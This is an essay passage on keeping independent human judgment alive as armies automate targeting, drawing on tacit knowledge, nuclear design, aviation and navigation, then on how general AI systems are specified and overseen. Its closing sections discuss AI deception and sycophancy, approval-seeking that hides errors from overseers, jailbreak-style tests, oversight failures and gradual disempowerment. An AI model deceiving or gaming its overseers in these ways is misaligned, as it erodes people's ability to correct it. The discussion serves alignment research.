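Courts in common-law countries store judgment without first turning it into a code. A judge decides a case and gives reasons, and later judges are expected to decide similar cases the same way.

In 1852, New York's highest court let a woman sue the maker of a mislabeled poison, although she had no contract with him, because poison was imminently dangerous. Judges then spent decades deciding whether other products, such as a scaffold and a coffee urn, were dangerous in the same sense. In 1916, Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable to a man injured when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed, reasoning that anything could be dangerous if its maker was careless enough. Cardozo could draw on past decisions and a practice of treating like cases alike, but he still had to see that a category built around poison made little sense for cars.

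An army could keep a similar archive of approved and refused attacks, with reasons, and software could search it for close matches. In the 1980s a program called HYPO compared trade secret disputes with earlier ones and produced arguments for both sides. But someone had chosen the features it compared. If the army's archive did not record whether people had taken off their body armor, a search could not match cases on that feature.

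### A surrender nobody has seen before

A model trained on examples might find such features for itself. Surrender is a good test because soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones and the law doesn't specify how they must do it. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

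Suppose an army trains a model to classify people on the battlefield as fighting, wounded or surrendering. Nearly all the surrenders in the training videos involve raised hands or a white cloth. But enemy soldiers have realized that raised hands are hard to see from directly above, so four of them surrender by taking off their helmets and armor, setting them out in a neat row, and lying face down a few meters from their rifles. In the training videos, men lying face down near rifles were usually shooting, so the model scores the four as 93 percent likely to be fighting.

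That score doesn't show how familiar the scene is. The model has to divide 100 percent among its three possible answers, and it can give one of them a high score even when the scene is unlike any in its training data. Engineers can add a second program that measures how far each new image is from the training data and alerts a person if the distance is large. It might catch this case, but it could miss it because the men, rifles and armor all look ordinary. Snowfall might trigger the alarm more readily, although it has no bearing on who is surrendering.

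A person watching the video might ask why anyone who meant to fight would take off his armor under an enemy drone. He would be using what he knows about armor and fear to work out what the men intended. He could get it wrong. A tired operator may see only four men lying down, and soldiers sometimes fake surrender to lure the enemy closer.

A more general AI model might do as well as this person. If it had learned from a vast range of text and images, it would have information about what armor is for and might recognize the surrender without having seen one like it. Engineers would then have stored at least some of the capacity to handle new cases. McDowell's argument doesn't exclude this, because he thinks people also learn from a few examples and some talk about them. He credits their success to a shared human way of life, and a model trained on what people write has some indirect access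 to that way of life.

Measuring how much of the capacity the model had would be hard. A test made up of known kinds of surrender measures only whether the model treats similar cases alike. Testers would have to invent new kinds and judge for themselves what each one meant. Combat might not expose a failure either. If the drone killed the four men, its log would record them as fighters, and retraining on that log would make the error more likely. The correction would probably have to come from outside the system, from a prisoner who explained the new signal or an officer who reviewed the video and wondered about the armor. Engineers could then easily add the signal to the training data.

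### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied scientists in the 1970s who were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that nobody succeeded using only published articles, and that those who did succeed had been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps people from writing it down:

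- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because it is secret or because nobody asked. The sergeant's rule about the sun was like this until an interviewer brought it out.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, like the balance of Polanyi's cyclist. Engineers can still build a machine that balances.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person acquires it by living there. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which requires an understanding of how drivers in that place behave.

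Collins thinks collective knowledge is the real obstacle for machines. Surrender depends on this knowledge, because a gesture counts as surrender only if soldiers on both sides understand it that way. Their understanding can change within weeks, so even a perfect copy of what soldiers know about surrender would go out of date unless someone kept it current.

### Bomb designers who could not write the textbook

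The best-studied military skill that might disappear is nuclear weapons design. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if countries stopped designing these weapons and nobody trained new designers, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes this loss of tacit knowledge among the things that could make disarmament hard to reverse.

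The two sociologists interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the study, describes design software of 100,000 to a million lines of code that still depended on experienced people. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosive yield came within 25 percent of it. At one laboratory, they received 150 to 200 reports a month on each weapon system about nicked or scratched parts and judged whether the damage mattered. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up, saying "It's too dynamic."

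A good description may be worth little on its own. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the American plutonium bomb. Even with Stalin's full backing, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that a large part of the difficulty was producing plutonium in a country devastated by war.

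There is also evidence against them. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, which gave them a motive to stress how much they relied on experience and testing. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, though most of those countries had little personal contact with earlier programs. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, designed one from unclassified sources. They never had to build it, so the experiment didn't test the skills of machinists and explosives makers, but able newcomers can still recover a good deal of the knowledge.

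The laboratories accepted a new program only after it had reproduced the results of earlier tests. But one designer pointed out that several models could fit the same results, and that one of them might be "completely wrong for some other set of circumstances" that nobody could identify beforehand. The same applies to targeting models. Like the man who wrote 1,004, a model could pass all its earlier tests and still go wrong in a new case.

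### Fogbank

The United States later did forget how to make part of a nuclear weapon. Fogbank is a secret material used in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. In 2000 officials decided to make more of it to refurbish old warheads. By then the agency responsible had lost almost all its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work. Government auditors found that it had kept few records.

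The new material did not work properly at first. The engineers found that the modern process removed an essential impurity from one of the original ingredients. The agency now considers the new Fogbank at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by opponents of new warheads, concludes that production only needed more emphasis and that officials had exaggerated the loss to justify new designs.

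The original workers didn't know the impurity mattered, so it was not tacit knowledge in any ordinary sense, and interviews with them would not have revealed it. An army's routines may include similar safeguards that nobody intended. If it takes ten minutes to reach the officer who approves a strike, some families may use that time to leave the building. An engineer who recorded the officer's judgment faithfully but built a system that applied it in a second would remove that protection.

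### A bomb can be tested

The comparison with weapons fails at one important point, because a recovered sense of when civilian harm is excessive cannot be tested as a weapon can. The Soviet designers knew they had succeeded when their bomb exploded in 1949, and the engineers who made the new Fogbank could compare it with the old.

MacKenzie observes that modern archaeologists who have learned to make stone tools can't be sure they use the same methods as their ancestors, though they can see whether the tool cuts. Suppose officers in 2060 learned proportionality from an archive and came to accept twice as many civilian deaths as the officers who compiled it. They might still feel entirely confident in their judgment. The archive would reveal the change, which is a good reason to keep one, but it would not show which generation was right.

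The comparison with Fogbank works better for judgments about facts. An army that had forgotten how to tell whether an approaching car was a threat could relearn this by searching cars, much as the engineers relearned how to make Fogbank by making it and examining the result.

American bomb designers have had to work without a full test since the country's last nuclear explosion in 1992. Before that, Livermore had insisted that it needed test explosions to be sure of aging weapons. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there, disagreed and thought experienced designers could vouch for the weapons if factories remade them. The laboratories began recording what their scientists knew in an archive that the Los Angeles Times (1995) compared to medieval manuscripts. Gusterson (2005) describes how they used simulations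 to train new scientists to look after weapons they could not test. These scientists could compare their simulations with measurements from decades of explosions, but an army has no similar collection of past strikes for which everyone knows how many deaths would have been too many.

Moral judgment is also much more widespread than skill in bomb design. In the late 1980s, the United States had about 50 good bomb designers. An army that neglected moral judgment could recruit people who had learned fairness and restraint elsewhere, as Hovd's account of Hugh Thompson suggests, though they would still need practice in reading a battlefield.

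Losing an old moral skill can also be an improvement. Commanders with practiced judgment approved the bombing of whole cities in the Second World War. A machine that had perfectly preserved their judgment would have kept applying it after most officers had come to reject it.

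## Ways to keep independent human judgment in use

An archive of old decisions doesn't give anyone practice in making new ones, so an army that automates targeting could reserve some decisions for people, or have officers judge a sample of cases before they see the machine's answer. It could also train officers in simulators, give them past cases to work through, and interview experts again every year or two. Airlines and the US Navy have already tried to preserve human skills that machines had mostly replaced, with mixed results.

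### Reserving some decisions for people

Vallor thinks giving up automated warfare altogether might be ideal, but doubts that armies would abandon something so useful. Vallor proposes automating only where human judgment is "consistently and gravely inadequate" and leads to morally intolerable errors, while leaving soldiers plenty of chances to use their own moral judgment elsewhere. Shooting down incoming rockets would probably qualify for automation, since people are too slow to do it.

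Vallor's test is harder to apply at checkpoints. Soldiers there have killed many innocent drivers, which is a reason to automate. But a checkpoint is one of the few places where soldiers can quickly find out whether they judged someone correctly. Vallor doesn't specify how many deaths make human error intolerable, so two armies could follow her proposal and automate very different tasks.

Reserving some decisions for officers preserves the whole skill of moral judgment, because the officer has to look for information, decide, and live with the result. It also takes more time, and leads to some additional deaths if the machine would have decided better. The most serious decisions are rare, so an army that reserved only those would give its officers little practice. It would need to reserve some ordinary decisions too, perhaps by leaving one district to human judgment for a month at a time.

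Vallor also suggests using AI to support soldiers' judgment. Software could point out morally important features of a battlefield, or show a soldier how well his pattern of decisions fits military standards of honor and restraint. At the checkpoint, it might alert the gunner that the sun is in the driver's eyes and leave the decision to him. He would still get practice making such decisions, though he might stop checking the sun for himself.

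### Airlines that let pilots fly by hand

Airlines have tried setting aside some flying for pilots to do by hand. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, began the policy with *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), after flight data showed an increase in manual flying errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand at suitable times, such as when the workload was low, but didn't require them to.

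Three years later, auditors from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA did not know whether pilots were flying by hand any more often. Only two of the nine airlines they visited analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

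The auditors also cited a 2010 test of 30 experienced airline pilots. Although 80 percent said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, the group's average scores on manual maneuvers fell short of the FAA's standard. An army therefore shouldn't rely on officers' own reports that they still think for themselves.

In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA asked airlines to permit and encourage manual flying and to let the captain decide case by case when it was appropriate. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. The FAA had also added manual maneuvers to airlines' required training. In 2020, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities*, it was still proposing a survey of how airlines had responded to the advice.

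Pilots still get little practice flying by hand. At three large airlines, they flew manually for an average of less than five minutes a flight, according to RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a safety group for the Americas. In a survey of about two dozen airlines, described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), respondents said pilots avoided manual flying because they feared the airline's monitoring software would flag small deviations. Officers might similarly avoid disagreeing with a targeting model if each disagreement went on their record.

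There is better evidence that practice helps pilots fly by hand. The RASG-PA advisory describes a simulator test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew more accurately by hand than long-haul pilots. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but recent practice seemed to matter more than total flying hours once a pilot had a few thousand.

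### Judging cases before seeing the machine's answer

An army can make sure officers practice moral judgment by assigning them cases drawn at random. Each officer receives the same intelligence the machine had, writes down his decision and reasons, and only then sees the machine's answer. The officers' decisions give auditors an independent standard for checking the machine and give engineers independent labels for retraining it.

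Blind sampling can also reveal whether the machine is influencing the officers who review its recommendations. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose officers reject 10 percent of proposed targets when they see the machine's answer first, and 15 percent when they judge blind. The army assigns cases to the two conditions at random. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). The number of cases it needs in each group is

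n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, n is about 690.

Officers need the same time in both conditions, or the army would partly be measuring the effect of haste. At half an hour per case, the 1,380 cases would take 690 hours, or about 17 weeks for one officer and less than two weeks each for ten. Every officer should judge cases in both conditions, so that one unusually strict officer doesn't distort the comparison.

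Most armies could spare ten officers for two weeks, even in wartime. Delaying each strike by half an hour would be harder, because a target such as a rocket launcher can drive away in minutes. The officers could instead judge urgent cases later, from a copy of the file saved at the time and without knowing what happened next. An army that can't spare this much time probably isn't reviewing its ordinary recommendations carefully either.

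Comparing the officers with the machine itself can take fewer cases, because both judge the same ones. If the officers rejected what the machine approved in 8 percent of all cases, and approved what it rejected in 3 percent, about 340 cases would be enough. The result wouldn't show who was right. Officers disagreed widely in the experiment by Statman and colleagues, so two officers should judge some of the cases separately. If they disagree with each other as often as with the machine, their disagreements with the machine reveal little.

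Random samples are poor at finding rare errors:

| What the army wants | Cases to judge |
|---|---|
| To tell a 10% rejection rate from 15% | 690 in each group |
| To tell a 10% rejection rate from 12% | 3,840 in each group |
| A 95% chance of including an error that happens once in 5,000 cases | 15,000 |
| The same chance, if all these errors happen near hospitals, 1% of cases are near hospitals, and officers judge only those | 150 |

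A sample of 690 cases has only about a 13 percent chance of including an error that occurs once in 5,000 cases, and that error might be an attack on a full hospital. Judging 15,000 cases at half an hour each would take one officer nearly four years.

Deliberate selection can reduce the work to 150 cases, but only if someone already suspects that hospitals are the problem. An army could also select cases that scored just above the threshold, or that two versions of the model scored differently. It would still need some random cases to find errors nobody had thought of, such as mistaking the traders' drainpipes for rocket tubes. Analysts also can't use the selected cases to estimate how often officers reject targets in general unless they correct for the selection.

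### Simulators and mock villages

Officers can use a simulator to practice decisions that are rare or too dangerous to rehearse for real. Vallor's doubt about the moral weight of simulations is plausible, because a soldier who knows nobody can die may learn to recognize a harmless driver but not to wait when waiting endangers his friends.

Evidence from aviation supports part of this doubt. The training expert quoted by Halldale calls simulators "fantastic tools" but also very forgiving, and says that real flights involve fatigue and surprise. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study that presented pilots with some emergencies in the predictable way usual in training and others less predictably. The study found that pilots' practiced responses might not carry over well to real flights. Trainers can fix some of this by not announcing what is coming,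 but they can't make the danger real.

Armies have also tried to make simulations more realistic by using role players. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army and Marine Corps built mock villages where troops practiced dealing with civilians. Klein and Borders thought the villages seemed quite valuable but were very expensive, since they needed many role players and took a long time to arrange. A war in another country would require new villages based on its culture.

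Designers of a checkpoint simulation decide how often an approaching car carries a bomb. If they make one car in three explode to keep the drills interesting, soldiers will learn to shoot too readily. Designers can avoid this by using records from real checkpoints, provided the records include the drivers who stopped.

Simulators can also be used to find out who has lost a skill or never had it. The US Navy tested 164 randomly chosen junior officers who had already qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. According to Military Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship*, only 27 passed with "no concerns", while the performance of 108 raised some concerns and that of 29 raised significant ones. An army could test officers' judgment of checkpoint cases in the same way.

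It may take many years to find out whether new training has worked. In GAO's *Navy Readiness*, senior officials said it could take 16 years or more to know whether changes to ship-driving training had made commanding officers better ship drivers.

### Recorded cases and repeated interviews

Written cases are much cheaper than mock villages. The Marine Corps Gazette used to print tactical problems for readers to solve and publish the best answers a month later. Klein and Borders believe such exercises work best in a small group with a skilled leader. They have no data on this, but they have seen mediocre leaders get disappointing results. Attaching experts' reasons to each case, as ShadowBox does, reduces the need for a skilled leader.

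An officer can work through more hard cases in a week than he might meet in a year of war. But like the medics' dilemmas, written cases supply facts that he would have to discover in the field. Video helps because he has to find the clues himself.

Records go out of date as the enemy adapts, so an army would have to repeat its expert interviews at fixed intervals, perhaps every year. Twenty two-hour interviews take 40 hours, plus analysis time. Interviewers could include a few of the previous year's cases to see whether experts now judge them differently.

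Interviewing experts on a fixed schedule may not be enough. Klein and Borders describe a theory that experts keep their picture of how things work until a failure forces them to rethink it. If that is right, an army should also interview them soon after something goes badly wrong. Repeated interviews are also of little use if the experts have spent the year approving a machine's recommendations.

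### The Navy's return to the sextant

The US Navy let celestial navigation lapse and later revived it. Sailors used to find their position by measuring the height of the sun and stars with a sextant, until GPS let them do it far more accurately. Arneson (2015) reports in *Charting a New Course* that the Naval Academy dropped the subject in 2006. The Navy's head of training told Michigan Public (2016) that young officers had to learn a complex electronic system and that "we don't have infinite training time available".

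The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in celestial navigation in 2011, and the Naval Academy followed in 2015, as concern grew that an enemy could jam GPS or attack ships' computers. At first the Academy offered only three hours of theory. Ocean Navigator pointed out that Academy students did not learn to use a sextant, while officers at the Surface Warfare School got 26 hours of classes and sextant practice.

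The Navy could get help with celestial navigation from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it and shared some of its curriculum, according to TheBlaze's *There was a stir when the Naval Academy stopped teaching this* (2015). In 2016 one of the academy's students practiced with a sextant aboard the destroyer USS Benfold, whose commander described the cadets' help in Harts's *CelNav US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*. An army that had automated too many moral decisions might similarly turn to an ally or a police force whose members still made such decisions themselves.

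In 2022, the crew of the 45,000-ton USS Essex navigated by the stars, without GPS, for more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to the San Diego area. The trip took six days. According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, other sailors secretly tracked the ship by GPS and had orders to intervene if it went ten miles off course. It was off course by two miles on average and never by more than five. The crew had trained on earlier legs of the deployment by separately plotting the ship's position by the stars.

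The Navy now requires ships crossing the open ocean to practice celestial navigation. It lengthened its course for navigators from five weeks in 2025 to seven, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. The course supervisor says students who start with the old methods can look at the electronic display and say "that doesn't look right". An auditor of a targeting model needs the same ability, but the evidence here that the training builds it is the supervisor's opinion of his own course.

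Sextant navigation is easier to revive than a sense of proportionality, because its method was recorded in textbooks and navigators can check their answers against GPS.

### If practice costs lives

If the machine decides better than officers do, people may die because some decisions are left to officers for practice. Suppose an army makes 10,000 decisions a year about whether to attack, and the machine wrongly attacks in 1 percent of cases and officers in 2 percent. Reserving 500 of the decisions for officers would lead to about five more wrongful attacks a year.

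A defender could reply that practiced officers might save more people than that. If the officers found a fault that added a tenth of a percentage point to the machine's error rate, correcting it would prevent nearly ten wrongful attacks a year. But nobody knows how often they would find such a fault. The people who died during the practice would also have a strong complaint, even if others were saved later.

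Airlines have pilots practice manual flying when the risk is low. The Regional Aviation Safety Group–Pan America (RASG-PA) accepts that newer cockpit technology has reduced fatal accidents, but it still recommends manual flying after the crew has considered the weather, traffic and fatigue. An army could likewise reserve some decisions for human judgment, choosing those where a delay is harmless and soldiers can check the situation in person.

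Officers can also judge the same cases as the machine, as in blind sampling, while the machine's answer determines what happens. This takes only time, but the officer knows that his decision has no effect, so Vallor's doubt about simulations also applies.

On the Essex, people had control and the machine was the backup. That worked because a ship drifts off course slowly enough for someone to correct it, whereas a shot cannot be undone. An army could get a similar benefit by having an officer decide first and attacking only if the machine then agrees. The officer would still get practice at decisions that matter, because his refusal would stop an attack, but he could not cause an attack that the machine would have rejected. Some of his refusals would spare real attackers, so most of the resulting harm would fall on his own side's soldiers.

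Practising on past cases puts nobody at risk. When the officer has to judge a question of fact, such as whether a car carried a bomb, the trainer can tell him afterwards whether he was right. But the trainer has to disguise well-known incidents, because an officer who has read about the Kabul strike will recognize the white Toyota in the courtyard and know not to fire.

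## The same dependence in specifying the values of general AI systems

Companies that build chatbots and other general AI systems also rely on human judgment to specify how the systems should behave. People rate a model's answers, staff write down how the model should act, and experts write tests for it. People practice most of this judgment in daily life, unlike soldiers' judgment of attacks. But the people who supply it increasingly use the same AI systems, so their judgment may stop being independent.

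### Ratings, written principles and tests

A company shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Engineers train a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In a common version, people should choose an answer that scores one point higher than its rival about 73 percent of the time. Meta used more than 1.4 million comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The method assumes that people can recognize a better answer even if they couldn't write one or explain their choice. This assumption is reasonable for a recipe but less so for a long legal brief.

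People who write principles for an AI system must be able to say what good conduct is and foresee where two principles will conflict. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes at length how the company wants its model Claude to behave. An earlier version listed standalone principles. The new one mostly explains reasons, because Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It compares Claude to "experienced senior professionals" whom people trust to decide without a checklist. Such professionals developed their judgment by making decisions and seeing the results, so the comparison depends on someone still knowing what a person with that experience would do.

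OpenAI relies more on explicit rules in its Model Spec, which also ranks instructions from the company, software developers and users. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that dozens of people have written parts of the Spec. The company doesn't expect smarter models to make it unnecessary, since "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". OpenAI revises the rules when users complain or testers find an ambiguity. Its *Model Release Notes* describe the revision of August 18, 2026, which clarified how a model should handle false premises and removed outdated guidance for older models.

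Experts who write tests have to know what a failure looks like and how a model might pass without improving. Chen and colleagues, for example, used tests in which a harmful request was reworded, placed inside a role-play, or accompanied by a string of text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. Another AI system often grades the answers, but a person has decided what counts as failing.

### When a model repeats its users' opinions

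*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that could undermine the ratings. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them. The users take this as outside confirmation and become more confident, and the next version of the model learns from their increased confidence.

Their formal model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Everyone keeps making new measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines people's estimates and reports the result back to them. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each time confidence passes from the people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by

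(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is below 1, the borrowed confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the right value. If it is above 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate. Errors in the earliest measurements then dominate, and the group settles on a wrong value. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cause this, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

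This result is more pessimistic than the retraining calculation for targeting models, in which even a small share of independent labels eventually corrected the model. Independent evidence keeps arriving here too, but people don't realize that the AI's confidence came partly from their own opinions, so they count those opinions repeatedly. People who understood this could discount the AI's answer. Qiu and colleagues add that fact-checking works against lock-in, and that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

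They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarized their own views. On all four topics, they converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can operate in ordinary language, but real people may change their views less readily than language models told how much to trust an authority.

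The data are mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users. Over about a year, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. Among the most active users, tracked individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because something else may have changed at the same time. A loss of variety also doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false.

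A company can't solve the problem just by checking that a person wrote each rating or article. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes the article himself. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, though its opinions came from the model. A rater who had asked a chatbot about the same subject a week earlier would also appear independent.

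### Knowledge collapse and gradual disempowerment

Peterson worries about what people know, not how confident they are. He defines "knowledge collapse" as a progressive narrowing of "the set of information available to humans" (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). In the summary given in *Doom Researching* (2026), language models tend to give answers near the center of their training data. People who rely on them see less of the rest and write less about it, so the next model has even less of it to learn from.

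Peterson's work, which Qiu and colleagues list among theories and simulations of AI's influence, explains how knowledge could narrow but does not show that it has. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model of knowledge collapse in which AI replaces human effort without replenishing the knowledge this effort produced. The result depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI is available, which nobody had measured for the model.

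People may be able to prevent such a decline if they notice when a copied answer is wrong. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues (not the sociologist Harry Collins) in which people can learn for themselves or copy an AI that tracks the population's average. Easy copying alone doesn't make the population better off, because copiers depend on others to keep the information current. The population does benefit if people go back to learning for themselves after a copied answer fails. But an officer who copies a machine's judgment about whether harm is excessive may never find out if it was wrong.

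Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power even if no AI system ever tries to seize control. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, vote, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. For instance, an army has to consider whether its soldiers will obey an order, but it would not have to if machines replaced them.

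Kulveit and colleagues argue for this from current trends and incentives, without a formal model or measurement of the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would matter here even if people's judgment stayed excellent, because they might no longer be able to make anyone act on it.

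### Helping people judge systems better than themselves

People may not need to match an AI system's skill to supervise it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term "scalable oversight" for research on aligning models smarter than humans. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. At the checkpoint, one system might argue that the driver was ignoring the signals, and the other might point out the low sun. An inexperienced officer who would have missed the sun could still recognize that it mattered.

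Researchers also test whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's imperfect labels. Suppose the weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong one reaches 90 percent when trained on correct answers. If it reaches 80 percent when trained only on the weak model's answers, it has recovered

(80 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) ≈ 67 percent

of the gap. (These figures are invented.) In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to do this.

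This research is encouraging for an army whose officers have lost practice at judging facts, because their successors might still be able to supervise a machine that judges facts better than they do. But researchers can calculate the recovered share only when they know the correct answers, so they can't calculate it for questions of proportionality.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that existing methods are enough even for AI research. They argue, without new experiments, that some important tasks lack clear criteria and that people make systematic errors in judging them. If engineers train a system to win people's approval on such tasks, its remaining errors will be concentrated among the ones people are least likely to catch. Debate may not help when many pieces of evidence share a hidden flaw. Scientists usually correct such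 errors by trying again, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

### Who defined the failures

An August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence that AI can take over some of this work. Teams of five AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten failures in small language models, including deception and giving in to harmful requests. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

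The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The people spent up to eight hours on each idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method outperformed the people's ideas on all seven. For deception, it closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for the people. The comparison favored the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a person's idea did no better than those that chose their own, so human guidance on methods may no longer add much here.

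People had still defined all ten failures. The researchers chose ones that were already widely studied and had public tests, and the agents began with a survey of published methods. The choice of definition matters. The study describes sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, which, as worded, leaves out a chatbot that praises a bad poem unless the user had first called it good. The number of tests also mattered, because agents that worked on only one test for a failure did not find a fix that carried over to other tests.

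Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that has no test. Anthropic had this problem when it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehavior this severe, and it added tests for it afterward. ISAF's commanders similarly changed their guidance after strikes killed many civilians.

AI may also take over part of the search for new failures. Anthropic has a method for searching for types of question that reliably make a model violate its intended character. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier systems. Both would reduce people's work, but someone would still have to decide whether an unfamiliar behavior was a fault or an improvement.

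### How the military case differs

An army has far fewer decisions to learn from than a chatbot company, though this may matter less for training than it seems. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had an AI agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the finished model's 72 percent. An army could collect 2,400 examples but would have more trouble building the audit. Lock-in can also happen in a small group. If ten analysts each gave a targeting model's confidence a weight of 0.5, and the model gave each analyst's confidence the same weight, Qiu's number would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, well above the threshold.

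Military secrecy removes a source of correction that OpenAI relies on. Anyone can read the Model Spec and complain that a model broke it, but an outsider usually can't read the current rules of engagement or the intelligence on a target. An army therefore needs auditors with security clearances who don't answer to the commander whose decisions they check.

If officers disagree about a limit, a commander can choose one, within the law, and take responsibility for it. This gives engineers a clear specification, but the commander's choice may still be wrong. A company has to manage such disagreements among millions of users. OpenAI also calls its ranking of instructions a "chain of command", but its users can change many of the defaults, while the driver at the checkpoint is not a user of the military system and can't change any of its settings.

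Both kinds of system face people who try to defeat them. A chatbot company can often find a new trick in its records and test a fix the next day. An army may not learn how its enemy has changed tactics until people have died, and the new tactics may make civilians look more suspicious. Soldiers' knowledge of what is normal on a street therefore goes out of date faster than a rater's sense of what makes an answer honest.

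Chatbot users who get a bad answer can complain or switch to another company, but the family of a man killed at a checkpoint may have no way to reach the people who set the machine's threshold. Investigators have to seek out and interview such families, as the UN mission did in Afghanistan. The difference is partly one of degree, because general AI systems can also harm people who never use them.

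Specifying the values of general AI systems also requires human judgment formed independently of AI. A company could have some raters judge a question before they consult any AI, as officers would in blind sampling, and record which raters did so. People also need to be able to recognize new failures, and Vallor's worry about soldiers applies to alignment researchers too. If AI agents do most alignment research, few people may get the practice that taught today's researchers what to test for.

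The claim that automation removes practice applies less well to general AI systems. Everyday life gives officers no practice in approving attacks, but most people will keep dealing with lies, promises and unfair treatment however common chatbots become. They are therefore more likely to lose the independence of their moral judgment than their skill at it.

The success of Chen's agents carries over to military failures that people can define and test, such as mistaking drainpipes for rockets, but not to deciding how much civilian harm is excessive. An army also can't assume that a company's written principles apply to the model the army uses. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.
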